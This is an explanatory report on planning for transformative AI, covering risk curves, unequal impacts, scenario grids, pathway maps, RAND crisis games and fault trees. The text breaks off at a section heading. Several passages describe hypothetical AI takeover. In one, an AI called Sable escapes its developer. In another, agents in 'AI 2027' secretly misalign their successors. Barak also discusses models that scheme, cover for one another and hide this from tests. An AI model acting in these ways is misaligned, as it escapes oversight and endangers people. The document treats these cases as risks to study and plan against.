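# Planning for transformative AI: modelling worst cases and preparing for unequal impacts

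## Worst cases, unequal impacts and planning: the basic ideas

Planning for transformative AI means preparing for artificial intelligence that would change the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The governments, companies and researchers who do this work have to work out how badly things could go, and who would be harmed and who would gain. Both tasks rest on older ideas. Much of the vocabulary of risk comes from engineers who studied nuclear reactors, and economists and moral philosophers have long argued about how to compare one person's loss with another's.

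### What counts as transformative

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed, used the term "transformative AI" in 2016 to explain the purpose of its AI grants. It meant AI that causes a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reports that most people who encounter this definition misunderstand it, which he considers understandable.

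Writers use "transformative" to mean very different levels of change. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype*, some apply it to effects that AI already has on particular industries, some keep to the 2016 standard, and some use a definition in between. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) illustrates how high the 2016 standard is with the example of mass surveillance. A government with enough money can already use AI for this, which may permanently strengthen authoritarian rulers against dissent, but the change falls far short of an industrial revolution. The 2016 standard is the useful one for planners because governments already have ordinary policies for dealing with upheaval in a single industry.

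Transformative AI is defined by its effects, whereas terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" concern abilities, as LessWrong's forum entry *Transformative AI* points out. Nobody can therefore be certain that a system is transformative until the transition is under way, so planners watch abilities as a warning sign. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the level of ability that worries him. His "powerful AI" would outthink a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at once. Such a system could exist for some time before the economy reorganised around it, so planners need separate forecasts for the ability and the transformation.

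By late 2026 governments were acting on the risks of advanced AI. President Trump says that AI will eclipse the industrial revolution, and on 29 September six companies signed his White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact on safety controls. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports the accord alongside a leaked share prospectus in which Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Two weeks after the signing, the British government announced work on how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. The reason, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), is that such an incident could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies that governments are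 built to handle.

Britain's Government Office for Science has drawn up five AI futures for officials to test their policies against, as Aldane (2026) reported in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. Sytsma (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, draws lessons from 26 games at the research organisation RAND, in which players dealt with severe economic disruption from advanced AI. There is a case for planning even though none of this shows that transformative AI is certain to arrive soon, because the makers of the technology expect enormous gains and admit to grave dangers, and there may be little time to improvise.

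### Risk as three questions

The standard account of risk comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. To analyse a risk, they propose, is to answer three questions about a course of action. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer to the first question is a scenario, *s*, and the analyst attaches to it a probability, *p*, and a measure of damage, *x*. The risk is then the whole list:

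R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

An invented country can serve as an illustration. Its planners list four ways in which the next decade of AI might go.

| What can happen | Probability | Loss | Chance of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little disruption | 60% | $0 | 100% |
| Job losses in a few industries | 30% | $10 billion | 40% |
| Deep, lasting slump | 9% | $100 billion | 10% |
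| Economic breakdown | 1% | $2,000 billion | 1% |

The last column adds up the probabilities from the bottom. Plotted against the losses, it gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve.

TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives an often-used definition of risk as the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences, which is an expected loss. Kaplan and Garrick think this is misleading. A 1% chance of losing $2,000 billion has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $20 billion, but a country can budget for the certain loss and might not survive losing $2,000 billion. Kaplan and Garrick want planners to keep the risk curve rather than reduce it to one number, and to say how unsure they are about it.

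They also separate a risk from a hazard, which is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is a large risk in a rowing boat but a small one in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. This distinction is easy to lose in discussions of AI. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, complain that most published estimates of AI risk stop at tests of what a model can do. A test score is evidence about the hazard, but it cannot by itself give a likelihood or an amount of harm, because those also depend on who would misuse the model, against which target, and with what safeguards in the way.

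A list of scenarios can always miss one. Critics of an American reactor study made this objection, and Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a category, "other", for everything the analysts had not thought of. Analysts can start estimating its probability from the fact that no such event has happened in all the years of operation so far. This approach works better for reactors than for AI, because AI is changing so fast that a few years without such an event are weak evidence about the next few.

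### Four different "cases"

Planning for "the case" may mean any of four things, and the table gives a different answer for each.

The most likely case is little disruption, and a planner who prepared only for that would do nothing. The expected case is the average loss across all the rows, weighted by probability, which is 0 + 3 + 9 + 20 = $32 billion. This figure is useful for comparing budgets, but the country does not lose $32 billion in any of the rows.

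A worst-case scenario describes a course of events that ends in the gravest outcome the planner treats as possible. Here that outcome is economic breakdown. For AI in general, the candidates include engineered pandemics and the permanent loss of human control. Planning for the worst imaginable case is impractical because people can always imagine something worse, and preparing on that scale would exceed any budget.

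Governments therefore often plan for a reasonable worst case, a severe scenario that is still plausible enough to prepare for. In the table this would probably be the slump. This compromise is sensible for hospitals and emergency stocks, but it depends heavily on where the planner sets the cutoff for plausibility. A cutoff just above 1% removes the bottom row, which accounts for $20 billion of the $32 billion expected loss. The risk from improbable but extremely harmful outcomes is called tail risk. A planner may have good reasons to leave it out of a particular plan, but someone else then needs to include it in theirs.

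### When nobody agrees on the odds

Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision cannot agree on the probabilities of different outcomes, or on the model for calculating them. A casino, by contrast, knows the odds at its roulette table, and an insurer knows roughly how many houses burn each year.

Kaplan and Garrick treat a probability as a degree of belief. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident that it will happen as that a coupon drawn from a basket of 1,000 will be numbered 632 or less. Assigning a probability this way doesn't require a long run of data. They add that two rational people with the same evidence must assess a risk identically, which implies that a lasting disagreement comes from a difference in evidence or from a mistake.

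That is partly right for AI. Touzet and colleagues note that outside researchers often cannot examine a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so some disputes might shrink if companies gave them access. But they also name causes of ignorance that access would not remove. There is little history of AI accidents to count. Developers also build models by fitting billions of numbers to data rather than by assembling parts they understand, so they have no design from which to predict how a model will behave in new situations.

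At the end of November 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI depends on how people build and govern it, and that the right choices can make it very small. One of the choices he announced was to delay pretraining Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland (2026) replied the next day for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

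Amodei and Lifland agree that choices change the odds. They disagree mainly about how long it would take to learn to make a superintelligent system reliably do what people intend, and no record of past cases can settle the question. Such disagreements can greatly change the expected loss. In the invented country, if one adviser puts the probability of economic breakdown at 1% and another puts it at 10%, taking the extra nine percentage points from the quiet scenario, the expected loss rises from $32 billion to $212 billion, although the most likely case stays the same. Averaging the two figures would give a number that neither adviser believes. Decision theorists have devised rules for choosing a policy without agreed probabilities.

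### The fourth question: who bears it?

Suppose everyone agrees on the odds. A country of 10 million people, each earning $30,000 a year, must choose between two policies on automation. Either policy carries a 20% chance of a shock that destroys $30 billion of income. Policy A would spread the loss over everyone, while Policy B would concentrate it on a tenth of the population, such as clerical workers.

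| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the shock | 20% | 20% |
| Total loss if it comes | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Expected total loss | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| People who lose | 10 million | 1 million |
| Loss to each of them | $3,000 | $30,000 |

The two policies have the same expected total loss and the same average loss, $600 a head. Their full risk curves are also identical, because the scenario, its probability and the total damage are the same in both. Yet under A everyone loses part of a year's income, while under B a million people lose a whole year's income and everyone else loses nothing. The policies differ only in how the losses are distributed, and adding up the losses removes that information.

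A risk estimate can easily keep track of who bears the losses. Kaplan and Garrick allow damage to have several dimensions, such as lives and property, and these can also be groups of people. A then costs clerical workers $3 billion and everyone else $27 billion, while B costs clerical workers $30 billion and everyone else nothing. Concluding that B is worse requires a judgement beyond these figures, such as that losing $3,000 harms a family more when it is the last of their money. Economists express this judgement by giving extra weight to the losses of the poor.

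It also matters whether people know beforehand who will be hit. If the unlucky tenth were drawn at random, each citizen under B would face a 2% chance of losing $30,000, which is again an expected loss of $600, and all of them would have a reason to insure one another. If everyone knows that the clerks will be the losers, the other nine million have no selfish reason to join. A government could still make them contribute. A levy of $3,000 on each of the nine million would raise $27 billion, enough to pay every clerk $27,000 and leave each person in the country $3,000 worse off, as under policy A. The total loss would therefore be a tolerable guide if compensation were automatic, but somebody has to legislate for it, collect the money and pay it out.

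The clerks in the example are highly exposed. Exposure is how much of a person's work or a country's economy AI could affect, whether for good or ill. One translator might double her output with AI while another with the same exposure loses her clients. What happens to the second translator depends on her adaptive capacity, meaning the savings, transferable skills, public support and other resources that help a person absorb a shock and recover.

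Inequality can also grow without anyone becoming poorer. If AI makes every household 1% richer and the owners of AI companies ten times richer, the gap between them grows. It may then keep widening by itself, because wealth brings political influence and money for further investment. Benefit-sharing means deliberately passing on money, access or capability from AI to people who would not receive it through the market. Plans for transformative AI do not always cover it. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by independent experts, concentrates on securing Europe's access to the most capable systems, on economic strength and on protection from shocks. It acknowledges that the distribution of the gains is an urgent question but leaves it out of scope. Guaranteed access would benefit Europe as a whole, but it would not determine which Europeans profited.

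A third inequality concerns who decides. Kaplan and Garrick hold that no risk is acceptable on its own, and that a rational person takes one only for the benefits that come with it. That reasoning works well when the same person receives the benefit and runs the risk, but it fails when a company collects the profit and strangers face part of the danger, because the strangers were never offered the bargain. They may not even know about the danger. Kaplan and Garrick show that risk depends on what the observer knows with a real case from Los Angeles, in which somebody put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said it was perfectly safe to reach in. Here, the person in danger knew the least about it.

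The White House accord, which Basu describes as formalising the industry's regulation of itself, gives a few companies much of the say over AI risks. American voters have an indirect voice, because an elected president brokered the accord and its text leaves room for later laws, but people in other countries have none, even though they would share in any global catastrophe. Who does the planning also affects what counts as the worst case. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at AI companies have been privately rehearsing the aftermath of a disaster, and the News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic prepare for public backlash after catastrophic AI event* (2026) describes the exercises as preparation for the public and political reaction. That reaction may well be the worst case for a company, but people caught up in the disaster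 would have much more serious things to fear.

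## Building worst-case scenarios and rehearsing them

Planners have to decide what kind of outcome counts as a worst case before they can work out how it might come about. People who study AI risk give several answers, and a plan that suits one kind of outcome can be useless against another, or even make it more likely.

### The kinds of worst case

The worst case that gets the most attention is AI takeover, in which AI systems acquire goals that their developers never intended, take control away from people and perhaps kill everyone. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026) recounts a version from Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI called Sable escapes from its developer and creates a virus, and people are so desperate for a cure that they give Sable computing power and physical resources. Sable uses these to become more intelligent,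 and makes the Earth uninhabitable while pursuing its own goals.

In mass-casualty misuse, people stay in charge of the AI and use it to kill on a huge scale, for example with an engineered disease. Humanity might well recover from such an attack. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls harm "catastrophic" when it is on the scale of several million deaths, and "existential" only when it threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

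A small group could also use AI to rule permanently. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes regimes with such a large military lead, or such thorough surveillance and persuasion, that nobody could resist or change them. Barak would count this as a failure even if everyone were well off. Even without a coup or takeover, people might gradually hand over decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take them back. Chin treats this as a separate risk from a sudden loss of control.

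Economic collapse is hard to define because AI could ruin workers while output soared. In a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) modelled an extreme scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year. *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (CitriniResearch, 2026) is a fictional memo dated June 2028, in which AI succeeds as optimists predicted and this causes an economic crisis.

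Some futures could be worse than extinction. Researchers use the term s-risks, short for suffering risks, for the danger of outcomes with far more suffering than history has contained. In one of Martin's scenarios, ideologies that glorify suffering spread more easily than others while AI is transforming society, and they permanently alter human values. People might also create vast numbers of conscious AI systems that suffer. Whether such a future is worse than extinction depends partly on philosophical assumptions, including whether suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness.

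Which preparations are worthwhile depends on the outcome. Early detection, vaccines and protective equipment can still save many lives after an engineered pandemic begins. Nobody can respond to extinction, so all preparation for it has to go into prevention. Some safeguards against terrorists could help a dictator. Martin warns that a government might introduce mass surveillance to catch people who misuse dangerous AI, and then extend it to everything else. Barak sees a wider conflict between restricting access to AI and spreading it. S-risks also complicate planning, because a plan that only keeps humanity alive does nothing about cruel values or suffering machines.

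Planners also can't ignore lesser disasters. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning for AI, points out that misinformation would not end humanity by itself but could leave society less able to deal with a threat that might. An accident could leave society better prepared if people took it as a warning.

Martin tried to rank the dangers from misuse by scoring each scenario from 1 to 10, once for its likelihood and once for its chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The scores are based on first impressions. War ranked as the biggest threat, with high severity and moderate plausibility. Martin judged social decay, in which unrest, failing institutions and cheap weapons wear a civilisation down, to be more plausible but less severe. The scores are too rough to use for dividing up a budget, but they are specific enough for critics to dispute.

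### Combining parameters

Planners use scenarios partly because forecasting AI has gone badly. Convergence Analysis cites a tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute gave AI specialists and proven forecasters incentives to persuade one another. After months of debate and thousands of forecasts, the two groups still disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI. Scenario planners temporarily set that dispute aside and ask how a policy would fare in each of several futures.

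Planners generate possible futures by choosing parameters, which are uncertain features of the world that affect what anyone should do. Common choices are when transformative AI arrives, how fast it improves after that, how hard it is to align (make it reliably pursue the goals people intend), and how many developers are close to the lead. Each scenario is one combination of values for these parameters. In a small example from Convergence Analysis, three possible dates for human-level AI and three levels of technical difficulty make a grid of nine scenarios.

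Even this small grid shows that the best arrival date for AI depends on how hard alignment is. Taking the parameters one at a time, a planner might prefer AI to arrive in 20 years rather than five, and alignment to be easy rather than hard. But if alignment is easy, an early arrival might be better, because people would enjoy the benefits sooner.

Grids quickly become too big to read. Ten parameters with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, and a planner who spent one minute on each would need more than 18 years of nonstop work. Convergence Analysis puts the limit for reasoning through a grid directly at about four to six parameters. Hua and Belfield, who studied how well European competition law would work under different AI developments, had only 486 combinations but still considered nearly all of their parameters separately, so they gave up what they could have learned from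 the combinations.

Morphological analysis shrinks the grid by identifying pairs of values that cannot sensibly occur together and deleting every scenario that contains such a pair. The grid of almost ten million scenarios has only 1,125 pairs to check, and rejecting one of them removes 390,625 scenarios.

The Centre for Future Generations used this method for a set of scenarios completed in April 2025. Its team started with 25 parameters that could change an important decision, then narrowed them to nine that were as independent of one another as possible. These include whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster, and whether one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors. Each parameter is either true or false, so there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations.

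The team gives four examples of combinations that it threw out:

- An AI arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research. The team thought governments would be unlikely to make AI such a high priority without the rapid progress that automated research brings.
- Neither automated research nor a reliable method of alignment. AI would probably be less capable in such a world, so alignment would matter less.
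- A clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China, and no international safety agreement. An American company cannot be a year ahead of everybody while the United States is less than a year ahead of China.
- Powerful models that anyone can download, without large-scale misuse. The team considered this plausible but less useful to policymakers than a future with misuse.

These exclusions reduce the 512 combinations to 210. Only the exclusion about the front-runner removes contradictory combinations, and they are contradictory only if the front-runner is assumed to be American. The other exclusions are judgements about what is plausible or worth a policymaker's time. The team also used judgement to group the remaining scenarios into about ten types, checking whether changing one parameter altered the lessons or only the details.

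That last check is useful for worst-case planning because a planner who kept only the ten most severe scenarios might end up with ten versions of the same war. A planner gains little by studying two terrible futures that call for the same preparations, and a milder future may be worth including if it calls for different ones.

The choice of parameters can matter even more than the exclusions, because a grid can't show a danger that depends on a missing parameter. CFG left out job loss, defined as AI adding at least five percentage points to American unemployment, because it saw this largely as a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes. It also left out a global economic crisis, which it treated mainly as something that could cut off funding for AI developers. Those are reasonable choices for a study of how AI might develop, but a finance ministry would need a different grid, because two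 countries could have equally autonomous AI and very different unemployment.

CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* concludes that there is no business-as-usual scenario, because even the wider use of existing AI could change work and culture. Support for this conclusion has to come from what existing AI can do. The lack of a business-as-usual future among the ten types would prove little by itself, since the team deliberately selected futures that matter for policy.

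Computers can handle much larger grids, but people still have to make judgements. Kilian and colleagues, whose work Convergence Analysis reviews, had 14 parameters and 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts about each parameter and used a computer to find four scenarios that captured clusters in the answers. The four scenarios are therefore only as trustworthy as the experts' forecasts, and doubts about expert forecasts were one reason for using scenarios.

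### Britain's reasonable worst case

The officials who compile Britain's National Risk Register set a reasonable worst case for each risk by leaving out highly unlikely variations. In the 2025 edition, the reasonable worst case for a pandemic is a respiratory disease that could kill up to 840,000 people in the country.

Officials write the scenario first and then estimate its likelihood. They look five years ahead for accidents and natural disasters but only two for malicious attacks, because attackers' intentions change faster. They place the likelihood in one of five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%, and separately score the damage to lives, the economy, essential services and so on. Hospitals and local emergency planners can then prepare for the same scenario, even if they disagree about its likelihood.

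This procedure would work well for a cyberattack carried out with AI. It works less well for the gravest outcomes because of the cutoff problem described earlier, in which officials discard the least likely variations before they estimate any likelihood. Slow dangers also fit poorly in a register of emergencies, because a gradual loss of human influence has no single moment that would trigger an emergency response. The British government analyses long-running risks, including those from AI, in a separate document.

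### Tracing a pathway

A grid describes the state of the world but doesn't show how people get hurt. Pathway maps do, and Chin draws them for six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Each map leads from a hazard through an event to its consequences. For a biological weapon, the hazard is a model with dangerous biological abilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

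People can intervene at the steps between an AI's advice and an attack. As Barak points out, someone who has learned from an AI how to make a weapon must still obtain materials, manufacture it and distribute it without getting caught. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and health agencies can watch for unfamiliar viruses and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. A planner who imagined only "an AI-designed pandemic" might miss these options and think only of restricting the AI.

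Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, so that measures for one danger can carry over to others that resemble it.

| Dimension | What it asks | Chin's answer for weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean to cause harm? | Yes |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something dangerous, or fail at something people need? | It succeeds |
| Entity | Does the risk come from people, AI or both? | People |
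| Polarity | Does it involve one AI system or several interacting? | One |
| Linearity | Does each step lead to the next, or do feedback loops make things worse? | Each leads to the next |
| Reach | Does the harm stay with those involved, or spread to outsiders? | It stays with those involved |
| Order | Is the harm direct, or a result of an earlier harm? | Direct |

The table's entry for reach is hard to accept, because almost everyone who died in an engineered pandemic would be a stranger to both the attacker and the AI company, which makes the harm external by Chin's own definition. External harms call for extra measures, such as assessing effects on people outside the transaction, so a planner who used the table as it stands would overlook most of the victims.

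Pathway maps work best when one thing leads clearly to another. In Chin's example of an indirect harm, mass unemployment leads to political breakdown, but causation could run both ways, since unrest would probably destroy more jobs. Convergence Analysis has the same concern about a more ambitious map by Clarke and colleagues, which connects 26 parameters to the probability of an existential catastrophe. Such a map conveniently represents a policy change as a change in one parameter, but its results are meaningful only if a great deal of preliminary work is right.

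### Working backwards from failure

Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, instead works backwards. He asks readers to imagine that within about a decade the arrival of human-level AI has gone terribly for the United States or humanity, and then to ask what could have caused it. His answers are catastrophic misuse, misaligned AI, the concentration of power in a few hands, and a shift in world power towards authoritarian countries. He adds a "hot mess", in which many problems combine and nobody can point to a single cause. He would bet on this outcome if AI does turn out badly.

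Working backwards from a disaster is a good way to find the conditions it depends on. Barak considers the fear that AI will make human labour worthless and create a permanent underclass. He thinks this could not last in a democracy, because voters in widespread economic pain would force the government to act. So he looks at what could undermine democracy. Existing laws do not anticipate AI surveillance. Courts and legislatures are adopting AI more slowly than the executive they are supposed to restrain, and a few people may have access to much better models than everybody else. The fear of a permanent underclass is therefore a reason to give courts, legislators and journalists good AI.

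The argument is convincing when most voters suffer. It is much weaker when the losses fall on a minority, such as the tenth of the population that lost a year's income in the earlier clerks example. That minority could easily lose every vote on compensation, and foreign workers who lost their jobs to American AI would have no vote.

Barak applies similar reasoning to AI takeover, which in his view requires systems that secretly pursue their own goals and cover for one another. In July 2026 he thought models mostly failed in less hostile ways, by misreading an instruction or following it too eagerly. He could not rule out that more capable models would scheme, and he acknowledged that testing for scheming is difficult and will get harder. For a planner, this means monitoring models throughout training to catch any scheming before the models become good at hiding it.

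A "hot mess" scenario is harder to use. If a thousand small failures add up to a disaster, removing any one of them achieves almost nothing, and planners can't tell from the analysis where to begin.

Planners can also use backcasting, in which they describe a future they want and then work out what would have to happen first. RAND (2025) and the Long Run Institute tried this at a workshop on AI in June 2024. Convergence Analysis suggests that this may be more practical, because it is easier to design a policy to reach one good outcome than to avoid a long list of bad ones. The danger is that planners become attached to their good future and stop looking for ways it could fail.

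### Telling the whole story

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) is far more detailed than any grid. In it, a company builds a series of AI agents, each of which helps to create and align the next. The agents become more powerful and less trustworthy, until the fourth secretly ensures that its successor is even further from what people want. The forecasters predicted that the race to build superintelligence would end in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Barak finds this story much more realistic than Sable's because it relies more on a chain of increasingly capable systems inside believable institutions than on one sudden leap.

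AI Futures' *AI 2040* instead shows a policy called Plan A succeeding, imperfectly and just in time. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence is delayed until 2040. The writers recommend Plan A and predict what would happen if governments adopted it, but they do not expect governments to do so.

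Writing a scenario in detail is useful because it can reveal that a policy proposal doesn't work. Someone narrating an international agreement must decide who signs, how inspectors detect a secret project and what the companies do in the meantime, all of which a one-sentence proposal can leave out. AI Futures calls this test "scenario scrutiny" and believes most AI policy proposals would fail it. Few people try it, because testing their own side's ideas risks embarrassment and testing a rival's is laborious work for little gain.

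A story in which a plan succeeds shows only that success is conceivable, because the writer can make the inspectors competent and the leaders sensible. For worst-case planning, it would be more revealing to keep the policy fixed and have a writer try to make it fail, perhaps by adding a government that cheats or a company that develops superintelligence a year earlier than expected.

The four techniques work better together than alone. A planner might use a grid to find neglected futures, reason backwards to learn what the bad ones depend on, and draw a pathway map to see where somebody could intervene. A detailed narrative takes a lot of work to write, so it makes sense to save it for a policy that a government is seriously considering.

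### Rehearsing the crisis

In a written scenario, the author decides how everyone behaves, while in a game those decisions are made by people who might have to make them in a real emergency. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, on artificial general intelligence, reports that its researchers have run hundreds of simulations. According to Girven, who works on the games, each lasts two hours.

In the national security games, RAND asks participants to play the senior officials who advise the American president. A facilitator acts as the national security adviser and presents a crisis. The players work out what it means, discuss options their staff have prepared, and agree on a recommendation.

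The rehearsed crises vary widely. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a game in which China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, while an American company says it already has AGI and wants help from Washington. Girven reports that over six runs the players repeatedly needed a credible way to verify technical claims, a workable arrangement for dealing with AI companies, and faster analysis of threats. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of a game about AI out of human control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten games, played by 119 officials, analysts and specialists, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic.

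The 26 economic games are the most relevant to unequal impacts. RAND ran them between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society, using two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". Sytsma and three co-authors reported in November 2026 that players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers so quickly that existing safety nets might not cope. The report concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. Beyond money for the unemployed, the players thought the country needed new capabilities, and new procedures agreed in advance, for a time when economic stability, public trust in institutions and technical control of AI might all be failing.

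How well a safety net works depends on how quickly people lose their jobs, which its budget may not reflect. A retraining scheme can help a few thousand clerks a year find other work. If a million clerks lose their jobs in the same year, the scheme will have too few teachers and other occupations will have too few vacancies, even if the legislature approves the money immediately.

Some of the missing tools lie outside government. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, drew on five tabletop exercises, interviews and earlier research. They suggest that employers, unions and charities prepare for job losses by planning how to retrain and redeploy workers. Investors, insurers and large customers could demand safety measures from AI developers before doing business with them. Even a small company that uses AI could put a named executive in charge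 of it, list its uses, and ensure a person can overrule it on important matters. Companies could start on much of this under existing law.

Girven describes the aim of these games as preparedness, not prediction. RAND wrote severe disruption into all 26 economic games, so their number is not evidence of how likely such disruption is. The players' warnings are also the opinions of people who have just spent two hours in an imaginary crisis. But the games do produce evidence about preparedness. When experienced officials cannot think of anyone who could verify a company's claim to have built AGI, they have found a real gap in today's government, whether or not a company ever makes the claim.

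A game's findings depend on who plays and what they have to decide. Advisers to an American president will look for American options. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted its own full-day exercise in spring 2025 with participants from government, academia and business, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

In 2026, the non-profit Partnership on AI held a workshop for people who seldom plan together. About a third of the participants came from industry, including leading AI companies, and most of the others came from labour unions or civil society, according to its *Planning for More Than One Future*. They worked through a slow and a fast version of 2030. In *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive*, the organisers explain that a concrete future gives such a group something to discuss other than abstract probabilities.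 This helps when a union official and an AI executive would never agree on the odds. But deciding how much money to spend on each future still requires either probabilities or a rule that works without them.

### Vivid stories and missing ones

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more believable but less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group about the same suspension combined with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

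A long AI scenario becomes less likely with each uncertain step it adds. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones have, the whole story has a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Adding two colourful details, each with a 50% chance, lowers the figure to below 3%, though many readers will find the new version more convincing.

Defenders of scenarios can reply that the details are there to test a plan, much as an engineer tests a bridge with a particular lorry without expecting that lorry to cross. AI Futures can fairly say this about *AI 2040*, which it presents mainly as a recommendation. The reply works less well for *AI 2027*, which did make a prediction. Readers should judge that prediction by the probability of all similar outcomes combined, since the published story follows only one of many routes to an AI takeover.

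Vivid detail can also distract readers from what the writer has left out. CitriniResearch called its memo "a scenario, not a prediction", but *Citrini's Scenario Is a Great but Deeply Flawed Thought Experiment* objects that the memo has AI spreading through the economy at tremendous speed without the gains in real wealth, or the other adjustments, that should accompany it. The critic still expects disruption well beyond a few industries, but more slowly. A formal model offers some protection against such omissions. Jones and colleagues have to derive output, wages and unemployment from the same assumptions about AI, so they cannot overlook the fact that cheaper production makes somebody richer, although they can still choose bad assumptions.

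The opposite complaint is that the worst case may be one nobody has described. When a 2019 survey asked AI researchers to divide the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI among five scenarios and "other", the median answer for "other" was 20%, as Martin reports. Their median confidence in their own estimates was only 2 out of 7.

Martin responded by using what the researchers had written about "other" to build new categories, including social decay caused by fragile automated infrastructure. This exercise is worth repeating regularly with people from different professions and countries, though the list will never be complete. A hospital manager or a central banker will imagine failures that an AI researcher would not.

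Planners can also prepare for effects without knowing their cause. Backup payment systems, emergency food stocks and a trusted way to reach the public would help after a cyberattack, a financial panic or an unforeseen accident. These preparations are relatively cheap, and people can justify them without agreeing about AI. But they work only if people survive the disaster and can still make their own decisions. The main protection against a route to extinction or permanent dictatorship that no one has described is to develop AI slowly enough for people to notice the danger while they can still stop.

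## Estimating how likely and how large the harm would be

Planners choosing which disasters to prepare for need to know how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Few AI disasters have happened, so analysts break a disaster into smaller events, estimate each one from records or expert judgement, and combine the estimates.

### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from the harm and works back to its causes. Suppose a country lets an AI system run its electricity grid, and planners want the yearly chance that this will cause a national blackout. A blackout happens only if the AI issues a dangerous command, an automatic limiter fails to block it, and the human operators fail to step in. Engineers call this an AND gate and multiply the probabilities. The dangerous command might come from a mistake by the AI or from false sensor readings. Because either is enough, this is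 an OR gate, and its probability is 1 minus the chance that neither happens. With invented numbers:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The AI makes a serious mistake during the year | 3% |
| Sensors send it false readings during the year | 2% |
| It issues a dangerous command (OR) | 1 − (0.97 × 0.98) = 4.9% |
| The limiter fails to block the command | 10% |
| The operators fail to step in | 20% |
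| National blackout (AND) | 4.9% × 10% × 20% = about 0.1% |

A tree like this helps planners decide where to spend money. Halving the limiter's failure rate would halve the chance of a blackout, whereas perfect sensors would still leave about three-fifths of the risk, because the AI would still make its own mistakes. When there are too many pathways to estimate, Touzet and colleagues suggest starting with the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the harm, which engineers call minimal cut sets.

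An event tree runs forward from a first event and branches at each point where something could go well or badly. Here the first event is the blackout, and the numbers are again invented.

| Is power back within a day? | Do emergency supplies last? | Chance, once the blackout starts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not needed | 90% | $1 billion |
| No | Yes | 8% | $10 billion |
| No | No | 2% | $50 billion |

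The average blackout costs $2.7 billion. With a 0.1% chance of one each year, the expected loss is about $2.7 million a year.

Joining the two trees at the blackout makes a bow-tie diagram, with causes on the left and consequences on the right. Touzet and colleagues sketch one for people losing control of a powerful AI agent. They put testing for strange behaviour and limits on computing power on the left, because these might prevent the loss of control, and an internationally agreed shutdown procedure on the right, because it might limit the damage.

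### Six steps from a scenario to a yearly loss

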